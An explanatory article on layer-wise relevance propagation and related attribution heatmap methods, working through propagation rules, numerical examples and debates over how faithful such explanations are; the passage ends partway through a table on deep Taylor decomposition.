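# Heatmaps of neural network decisions: layer-wise relevance propagation and how its explanations are tested

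## What does a heatmap of a network's decision claim to show?

A heatmap is a picture of which parts of an input mattered for one decision of a neural network. If a network labels a photograph "scooter", the heatmap gives every pixel a number and shows it as a colour, commonly red where the pixel counted in favour of "scooter" and blue where it counted against. For text, each word or word fragment (token) gets a number. Any procedure that computes such a map from a network and an input is an attribution method, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one example. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to divide the network's output score among the pixels by working backwards through the network one layer at a time.

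People want heatmaps because a trained network gives an answer without a reason, and sometimes gives the right answer for a bad reason. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, recall a case in which a network relied on a watermark that happened to be in the images. A heatmap that highlighted the watermark would expose the problem if it correctly showed what the network relied on, but checking that is much harder than computing the map.

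### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each with a number called its activation. To compute the activation of unit j, the network multiplies the activation aᵢ of every unit i that feeds into it by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and LRP builds its maps from these products.

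Many of these image networks are convolutional, which means they slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Pooling layers then keep only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It matters whether a method works from logits or probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit for its pictures of classes, because a class's probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same.

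### What would change the score, and what the score consists of

The question "Which pixels mattered?" is ambiguous even for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. It could mean which small change to the input would alter the score most. This is a question about sensitivity, and the answer is the derivative of f with respect to each input, which is the weight wᵢ (some methods report |wᵢ| or wᵢ² instead). The question could also mean how much each input contributes to the present score. The natural answer is a decomposition of the score into the terms wᵢxᵢ, which add up to f(x).

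The two answers can rank the inputs in opposite order. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who has put $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. The person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second.

| | First investment | Second investment |
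|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (w) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Decomposition (w × x) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Both rows are correct. The second investment is by far the better place to put the next dollar, while the first accounts for much more of the $115,000.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrated the difference by comparing a sensitivity map with an LRP map for a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map had large values on the empty street. These values make more sense as a measure of how changes would affect the score than as an explanation of what makes this a picture of a scooter, since painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the score. The LRP map marked only scooter-like structures. LRP is a decomposition method, so its map is meant to show what brought the score to its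 present value instead of zero. For the yes-or-no classifiers that Bach and colleagues started from, zero stands for complete uncertainty.

There is more or less only one way to decompose a linear model's score, but a deep network's score can be decomposed in many ways. The obvious requirement is conservation, also called completeness, which means that the numbers in the map should sum to the score. Bach and colleagues themselves point out that this is too weak to make a map meaningful. Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1, for a score of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives 1.5 and 0.5. The sum is right, but the input that lowered the score now appears as evidence in favour.

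Even sensible rules can disagree when inputs interact. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs outputs 1 when given 1 and 3. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note that their method gives all the credit to the first input, whereas the Shapley method from economics, which averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs, gives each input half. The credits sum to 1 under both methods, and they acknowledge that preferring one method is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone who publishes a heatmap should also publish its assumptions.

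### The rival methods

Five other methods are often compared with LRP. Each requires only the trained network and one backward pass through it, or a few hundred passes at most.

- *Gradient saliency*, from Simonyan and colleagues, is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, with the sign dropped and the largest value taken across the colour channels. It answers the sensitivity question. Because the sign is gone, it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.
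- *Gradient × input* keeps the sign of the derivative and multiplies it by the pixel's value. On a linear model without a bias this is exactly the decomposition w × x.
- *Deconvolution*, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied to trained classifiers, runs the network's operations in reverse. It puts values back where the pooling layers found their maxima, sets negative values to zero, and applies the filters flipped. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the ordinary gradient computation except at the ReLU: the gradient stops at units that were inactive on the way up, while deconvolution stops wherever the signal coming down is negative.
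- *Guided backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), stops the signal in both of those cases. The pictures come out sharper, but what it computes is no longer a true gradient, and the same holds for deconvolution.
- *Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The resulting numbers sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

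Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path because the gradient at a single point can be zero even when the input has affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient × input, although only x could have raised the output. Integrated gradients includes the slope between 0 and 1, so it attributes the full increase of 1 to x.

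### One decision, or what a unit has learned

A heatmap concerns one input, whereas some other visualisations aren't tied to any particular input. In activation maximisation, for instance, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the logit of a chosen class was high. The resulting image shows roughly how the network represents that class.

The features that distinguish a class on average can be mistaken for the reason a network classified a particular image as it did. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bicycle. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but if they are hidden in a photograph, they cannot be the reason for the network's answer, and the network may have relied on the cyclist instead. A method meant to explain individual images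 can also end up showing general features. Deconvolution gets its information about the particular image only from the pooling layers, so when Samek and colleagues applied it to a digit classifier without pooling, its maps no longer depended on the individual image. When the digit was tilted, the LRP map tilted with it, but the deconvolution map stayed the same.

### Why a heatmap is not an outline

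A good heatmap of a cat highlights the pixels that distinguish it from other classes, rather than covering the whole cat evenly. Samek and colleagues explain why with a handwritten "3". A map that covers the whole digit evenly explains very little, because an "8" contains all the strokes of a "3" and has more on the left. The middle bar and the empty space on the left, where an "8" would have ink, distinguish the two digits. A useful map has to put weight on those blank pixels because the missing strokes are evidence against "8".

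The evidence also depends on which answer is being explained. When Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the answer "9" for such an image, the heatmap showed the gap at the upper left in blue, because a "9" needs a closed loop there, and the gap at the lower left in red, because a "9" has no stroke there either. The evidence also depends on which classes the network has learned to tell apart. A classifier trained without any examples of a "3" cannot learn that such a gap matters.

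Some methods cannot show a gap if the image file codes the empty background as 0. Gradient × input, for example, is then 0 on every empty pixel, however much the network relies on the emptiness. The gap can appear only if the background has some other value or the method measures from a reference other than zero.

A heatmap can also mark an object's surroundings. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients marked pixels of both the insect and the leaf under it. The network may use leaves to recognise butterflies, and if it does, a map that marked only the butterfly would misrepresent its decision.

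### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the network computes, which is different from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a practical definition of a faithful heatmap as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the network reached its answer would not need the explanation. People judge its plausibility instead. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation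 marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misrepresents what the network did.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing how plausible a map looks from how the network behaves. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined networks whose training included an objective on their explanations, in a controlled setting with a shortcut they could exploit. More plausible maps were not associated with less reliance on the shortcut, nor did networks that behaved better automatically have more plausible maps.

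By this standard, the scooter comparison is weaker than it looks. Samek and colleagues preferred the LRP map partly because it highlighted the scooter and not the street, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also destroyed the regions that each map ranked highest and found that the score fell faster with LRP, which is at least evidence about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims that can be tested in this way, but they expect no method to pass for every network and input. They would rather ask how faithful a map is for particular networks and inputs than whether it is simply faithful or unfaithful.

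### Nobody has the true explanation

Suppose a heatmap for "scooter" highlights the street. Either the method is bad, or it is correctly showing that the network relies on the street. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of ran into this problem. When a test alters the image, the score may also drop simply because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. They therefore stopped relying on such tests and reasoned from axioms instead.

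Nobody has a correct heatmap for real data against which to check a network's heatmap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls such a ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined", since the right map depends on what the network happened to learn. The paper instead builds artificial data in which only certain pixels carry information about the class, by placing circles, squares and triangles on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Even then, one has to make the reasonable assumption that the trained network uses the shapes.

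Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a correct heatmap should show. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that influence the network's output, including spurious ones, from the relationship that holds in the data. Haufe and colleagues show how much these can differ, using a model that only adds two numbers. Let y be the thing to predict, let x₂ be a measurement unrelated to y, and let x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y perfectly. If y is 1 and x₂ is 5, then x₁ is −4, and the decomposition credits x₂ with +5. The largest positive contribution therefore comes from a measurement that carries no information about y on its own and only cancels noise in x₁. Haufe and colleagues say that LRP returns just the weights on linear models, while Samek and colleagues give w × x, but x₂ gets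 a non-zero value either way.

That map correctly describes the sum, but it doesn't follow that an input that entered the calculation is informative about the answer. Haufe and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such maps to check a model or its data, make scientific discoveries or decide where to intervene relies on that inference. On their argument, faithfulness can remain a goal, but it is not enough. The example also shows that "influence" is ambiguous. Changing x₂ only in the input file changes the model's output, but changing it in the world also moves x₁ the other way, so the output stays the same.

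Researchers have no true map to compare a heatmap against, so they test for properties that a faithful map should have, and they have proposed many. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations for the same output of the same model in opposite order.

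## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute a heatmap?

LRP needs two passes through a trained network. The first is the ordinary forward pass, in which the network classifies the input and the software stores every activation. The second runs backwards from the logit of one class. It divides the logit among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on until it reaches the input. In a colour image each pixel has three values, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues add up the relevance of all three to get one number per pixel in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

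The backward pass can start from any class, including one the network did not choose. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* suggests starting from the correct class when the network has made a mistake, because the map then shows which parts of the input counted towards that class.

### Constraints instead of an algorithm

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, and they stress that different algorithms with different results can satisfy them. Let Rⱼ be the relevance of unit j, and let the message Rᵢ←ⱼ be the part of Rⱼ that goes down to unit i, one of the inputs of j. The messages have to meet two conditions:

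- Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ, so the messages a unit sends down add up to the relevance it holds.
- Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ, so a unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it gets from all the units it feeds.

Conservation follows from these two conditions. The messages between two layers add up to the upper layer's total relevance when grouped by sender and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver, so the two totals are equal. The same holds for every pair of layers from the output down to the pixels.

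Conservation still permits the misleading division by absolute size from the previous section, which is Bach and colleagues' counterexample. For a linear classifier f(x) = b + Σ c_d, where c_d is the contribution of input d and b is the bias, the formula is

R_d = f(x) · |c_d| / Σ|c_d|

One way to divide the score f(x) among the inputs gives every input the same sign as the score. Bach and colleagues find it more meaningful to set R_d = c_d + b/V, where c_d is the contribution of input d, b is the bias and V is the number of inputs. These values also sum to f(x), and each input keeps the sign of its contribution, apart from the effect of its small share of the bias.

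They also suggest an ordering constraint. When a unit's relevance and total input are both positive, the larger of two positive contributions should get at least as much relevance as the smaller. The bad division satisfies this constraint too, because it goes wrong only on negative contributions. The constraints therefore allow many different divisions, and what LRP computes depends on the propagation rule, the formula for the messages.

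### The basic rule

The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Write zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ for the sum of all contributions to j plus its bias. LRP-0 is then

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The activation function does not appear in the formula. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that LRP usually passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, and report that this also works for smooth ones such as GELU. Bach and colleagues point out that the functions don't have to be differentiable, as they would for any method based on gradients.

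A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is enough to see the rule at work:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the score is f = 6 − 1 = 5. LRP-0 works backwards from this score.

1. The output's contributions are 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. They sum to 5, which is also the relevance to divide, so h₁ gets 6 and h₂ gets −1.
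2. The sum inside h₁ consists of 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂. Its relevance of 6 therefore splits into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.
3. The sum inside h₂ consists of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which makes 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂.
4. Adding up the messages gives 4 − 2 = 2 for x₁ and 2 + 1 = 3 for x₂.

The heatmap is (2, 3), which sums to 5. The input x₂ gets +1 through h₂ because h₂ lowers the score and x₂ reduces h₂, which raises the score.

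### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives exactly the same map as gradient × input. To see why, suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU passes its sum through unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ, and the zⱼ in the denominator of LRP-0 cancels:

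Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The sum includes only active units, because inactive units have no relevance to pass down. By the chain rule, this sum equals ∂f/∂aᵢ, so the property also holds for the layer below and eventually for the pixels.

The example confirms this. Both hidden units are active at (2, 1), so near that point f = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient is (1, 3), and multiplying it elementwise by the input gives (2, 3).

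The equality still holds in networks with biases as long as the denominator includes them, although the map then no longer has to sum to the score. It does not hold for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with a very small ε (the stabilised version of LRP-0 described below) is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio can become enormous for inputs near zero. In their experiments, LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units.

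Because of this equivalence, if LRP-0 were the only rule, a ReLU network would need no special backward pass, and the map would have all the faults of the gradient. In a deep network, the gradient tends to vary erratically between very similar inputs, a problem called shattered gradients, and maps that rely on it look like noise. Most of the other rules are meant to avoid this problem.

### The other rules

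**LRP-ε** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and two contributions, 10 and −9.9. The contributions sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 divides by 0.1 and passes down 100 and −99. With ε = 0.1, LRP-ε divides by 0.2 instead and passes down 50 and −49.5. These sum to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the unit's relevance. LRP-ε therefore does not fully conserve relevance, and the loss occurs mostly at units whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel. Samek and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes noise and makes the heatmap sparser.

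**The αβ rule** also avoids the cancellation, but without a stabiliser. It divides relevance separately among the positive contributions zᵢⱼ⁺ and the negative contributions zᵢⱼ⁻, whose sums are zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) interpret the first term as relevance for the inputs that excite the unit and the second as "counter-relevance" for those that inhibit it. If a unit with a relevance of 2 receives contributions of +3 and −1 from two inputs, the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives those inputs relevances of +4 and −2. LRP-0 would give them +3 and −1.

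The condition α − β = 1 ensures conservation only if the unit has contributions of both signs. The unit h₁ in the example has no negative contributions, so applying the formula literally with α = 2 would distribute twice the relevance of h₁. A larger β can also inflate the positive relevance in a map. Binder and colleagues derived upper bounds on the total positive relevance, which for β > 0 grow by a factor of 2(1 + β) with every layer, while negative relevance offsets the excess. Real maps may stay far below these bounds.

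**The z+ rule** is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 has no parameter to tune. If the score is positive, every relevance value is positive too, and the total can't grow. But the map can't show evidence against the class, and it tends to mark much the same features whichever class one asks about. The αβ rules also assume that the starting relevance is positive. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that a negative logit can flip the sign of the whole map.

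**LRP-γ**, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. It enlarges every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum in the denominator includes the bias as one more weight. With γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. Binder and colleagues point out that the denominator can come close to zero if γ is too small. This problem arises with activation functions that let some negative sums through, such as GELU. It doesn't arise for an active ReLU unit, because its sum is already positive and the extra term can only increase it.

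**The bounded-pixel rule**, or zᴮ rule, is for the first layer. LRP-γ and the αβ rule assume that the activations coming in are zero or positive, which holds after a ReLU but not necessarily for pixels. Let lᵢ and hᵢ be the lowest and highest values that pixel i can take, and let wᵢⱼ⁻ be the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The shares are in proportion to

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

If the weight is positive, this equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ, so the pixel gets credit for being brighter than the minimum. If the weight is negative, it equals (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ, so the pixel gets credit for being darker than the maximum. Neither expression can be negative. Because dark pixels can get credit, the rule can put relevance on empty pixels coded as 0, unlike gradient × input. The rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from Taylor expansions at each unit. For inputs without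 fixed bounds, the same theory gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and does not use the pixel values.

**The flat rule** gives every input of a unit the same share of that unit's relevance. It doesn't show which pixels in the unit's field of view mattered, so it's useful only for showing where that field lies, or for making a map coarser and easier to read. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that it is unsuitable for fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from the whole layer below.

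### One network, several heatmaps

The choice of rule changes the relevance scores even in the two-input network. LRP-ε with ε = 1 divides the output's contributions of 6 and −1 by 6 instead of 5, so h₁ receives 5 and h₂ receives −0.83. The next denominators are 4 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. h₁ passes 2.5 to x₁ and 1.25 to x₂, while h₂ passes −0.83 to x₁ and +0.42 to x₂. Each input receives a total of 1.67, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining third of the output score.

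The z+ rule assigns no relevance to h₂ because its contribution to the output is negative. All 5 units of relevance go to h₁, which splits them between its inputs in proportion to their contributions of 2 and 1.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, same as gradient × input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| z+ rule | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

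LRP-0 ranks x₂ first, while the z+ rule ranks x₁ first. Changing a rule's parameter can also change the order. LRP-ε ranks x₂ first for any ε below 1 and x₁ first for any ε above 1, although people normally use a far smaller ε. With LRP-γ, the order changes at γ ≈ 0.21, which is an ordinary value.

Removing either input lowers the score by 3, so leave-one-out scores do not show which ranking is right. Setting x₁ to zero gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, while setting x₂ to zero gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2. In both cases the score falls from 5 to 2. The two leave-one-out scores sum to 6 rather than 5 because the inputs interact. LRP-ε with ε = 1 also produces a tie, but only by coincidence, since any other ε would break it.

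These maps all come from the same network and input, and those that use LRP-0, LRP-γ or the z+ rule conserve relevance exactly. They differ in how they count x₂'s effect on h₂. LRP-0 credits x₂ for suppressing h₂, a unit that lowers the score, while the z+ rule leaves that path out. I don't think the constraints favour either rule.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications used one rule for the whole network, while later work assigns different rules to different layers. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, this practice spread before anyone had measured whether it helped. The typical combination uses LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0, in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and the flat rule or the bounded-pixel rule in the input layer. The software library Zennit includes one such combination, called EpsilonPlusFlat.

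The recipe is meant to keep the strengths of each rule. Near the output, LRP-ε keeps the signs that separate one class from another, and the gradient is not yet very noisy because only a few layers are involved. Samek and colleagues argue that closer to the input, it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel had a positive or negative effect, so it is more practical to favour positive contributions and let groups of pixels share the relevance.

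Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With LRP-0 or the z+ rule in every layer of the network VGG-16, the maps for "dog" and "cat" marked largely the same areas. The composite maps separated the two animals. Extending the flat rule from the input to all the convolutional layers turned the map into a coarse blob over the correct animal.

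They then measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the boxes people had drawn around the objects. Each score below is that fraction multiplied by the ratio of image area to box area, so that small objects count for more. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1.

| Method | PASCAL VOC images, CaffeNet | ImageNet images, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
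| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at the input | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| z+ rule throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |

LRP-0 did fairly well on CaffeNet but came last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the drop to depth: by their count, CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21. That fits the shattered-gradient explanation, but the two experiments also used different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

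The composites' lead is also less consistent than it looks in the table. Without the weighting for size, the α = 1 composite put 69.0% of its positive relevance inside the boxes on ImageNet, slightly less than the z+ rule (69.9%) and guided backpropagation (71.0%). The test also assumes that the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colours. The logit fell more when they covered the object, which supports the assumption on average, but a map would still lose points for correctly marking the background in an image where the network relied on it.

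The best choice of rules also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues report that using the z+ rule throughout did better than a composite on a network that answers questions about images, and that LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for text. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the z+ rule in every hidden layer. Parameter values matter too. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* compares settings on three image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a test that removes the most relevant regions first. The explanations were less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For SwinV2-Tiny, one of the three networks, the supplement gives γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1000 as an appropriate one.

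Samek and colleagues see the many settings as a strength, because users can tune them to the task if they have an objective measure of quality. Without one, users can easily keep adjusting the rules until the map looks right, which optimises plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### Pooling, biases and batch normalisation

Real networks also contain pooling layers, which the two-input example lacks. At a max-pooling layer, LRP sends all the relevance to the unit with the largest activation. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

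Biases are the main reason real heatmaps rarely sum exactly to the score. Suppose a unit's contributions total 2 and its bias is 1, so that zⱼ = 3, and its relevance is also 3. LRP-0 passes 2 down to the inputs, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. If the contributions instead total 4 and the bias is −1, zⱼ is still 3, but the inputs get 4, more than the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues allow for spreading the difference over the inputs to restore conservation, though it is unclear what such a share would mean for an individual pixel.

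Batch normalisation changes a unit's sum z to s(z − m)/d + t. During training, m and d depend on the data, but s, m, d and t are all constant afterwards. One can therefore merge batch normalisation with the linear layer before it by multiplying the weights by s/d and changing the bias b to s(b − m)/d + t. The merged network computes the same outputs, and LRP then only has to handle linear layers, activation functions and pooling.

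### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a close relative of LRP. It explains the difference between the score for the actual input and the score for a reference input, which plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. The network processes both inputs, and the backward pass divides relevance in proportion to how much each contribution changed. In Ancona and colleagues' account, with a bar marking the values for the reference, the standard rule is

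Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ(zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

The reference helps where a gradient is zero, as in the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. LRP-0 assigns x no relevance, just like gradient × input. DeepLIFT with x = 0 as the reference assigns x the full increase of 1, as integrated gradients does. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well with much less computation, but not in networks that multiply activations together.

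If a ReLU network has no biases and the reference input is zero, every reference activation is also zero and DeepLIFT reduces to LRP-0, so it gives (2, 3) on the two-input example. With (0, 1) as the reference, the score to explain is 5 − 2 = 3, and DeepLIFT assigns all of it to x₁ because x₂ equals its reference value. DeepLIFT users therefore have to choose a reference, much as LRP users have to choose rules.

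### What it costs

Computing an LRP heatmap takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Each additional class takes another backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and Samek and colleagues report that implementations on graphics processors can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second. Computing a leave-one-out score for every pixel of a 224 × 224 image would take 50,176 extra forward passes.

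The code for LRP can be short. A tutorial from TU Berlin covers LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ with one formula, changing only the transformation of the weights and the size of ε. The harder part is getting access to the network's weights and activations and working out a suitable rule for every type of layer.

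## Does any theory single out the right propagation rules?

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) concede in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice among LRP's rules had been mainly heuristic. They meant their theory to replace the heuristics with a derivation, but it yields the z+ rule only after several choices that the theory doesn't settle. A separate line of work starts from axioms and favours methods other than LRP.

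### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance moved. For a network f, an input x and a reference input x̃, this is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + remainder

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term disappears, and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, for which a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched. Only the building's pixels then differ between the two images, so only they can get relevance.

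The heatmap depends on the choice of root. The two-input network from the previous section computes x₁ + 3x₂ around the input (2, 1), where its score is 5. The nearest root is (1.5, −0.5), which gives a heatmap of (0.5, 4.5). Another root, (3, −1), gives (−1, 6). Both heatmaps sum to 5, with no remainder.

Deep networks have worse problems. The nearest root may be an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that the difference x − x̃ shows nothing a person could interpret. Searching for a root is slow and can fail, and the gradient is noisy. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe a more general problem underlying these in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region but can differ a lot between neighbouring regions. The first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root and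 the input lie in the same region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a usable root has to be very close to the input and may not exist.

### One root point per unit

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single Taylor expansion of the whole network with one for each unit. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, expands that function around a root, and uses the first-order terms as the messages to the lower units.

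The derivation is simplest for an active unit whose relevance equals its activation, Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), and whose bias bⱼ is zero or negative.

1. Choose a direction v and move away from the actual activations a along it, to ã = a − t·v.
2. The unit's sum falls by t · Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ, so it reaches zero at t = Rⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ. That point is the root.
3. The slope of Rⱼ with respect to aᵢ is wᵢⱼ, so the message to unit i is wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − ãᵢ) = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ.
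4. Now let vᵢ equal aᵢ where the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere. The products vᵢwᵢⱼ become the positive contributions zᵢⱼ⁺, and the message becomes (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, which is the z+ rule.

The z+ rule corresponds to shrinking the inputs that excite a unit until it switches off, while leaving the inhibiting inputs unchanged. The argument for this direction is that shrinking activations towards zero keeps them non-negative, as they must be after a ReLU. It also always reaches a root, because once the exciting inputs are zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain.

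Other directions lead to other rules. The unit h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 1 at the input (2, 1), and at least three roots are available for dividing a relevance of 1:

| Direction of search | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink only the exciting input | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | z+ |
| Shrink both inputs in proportion | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
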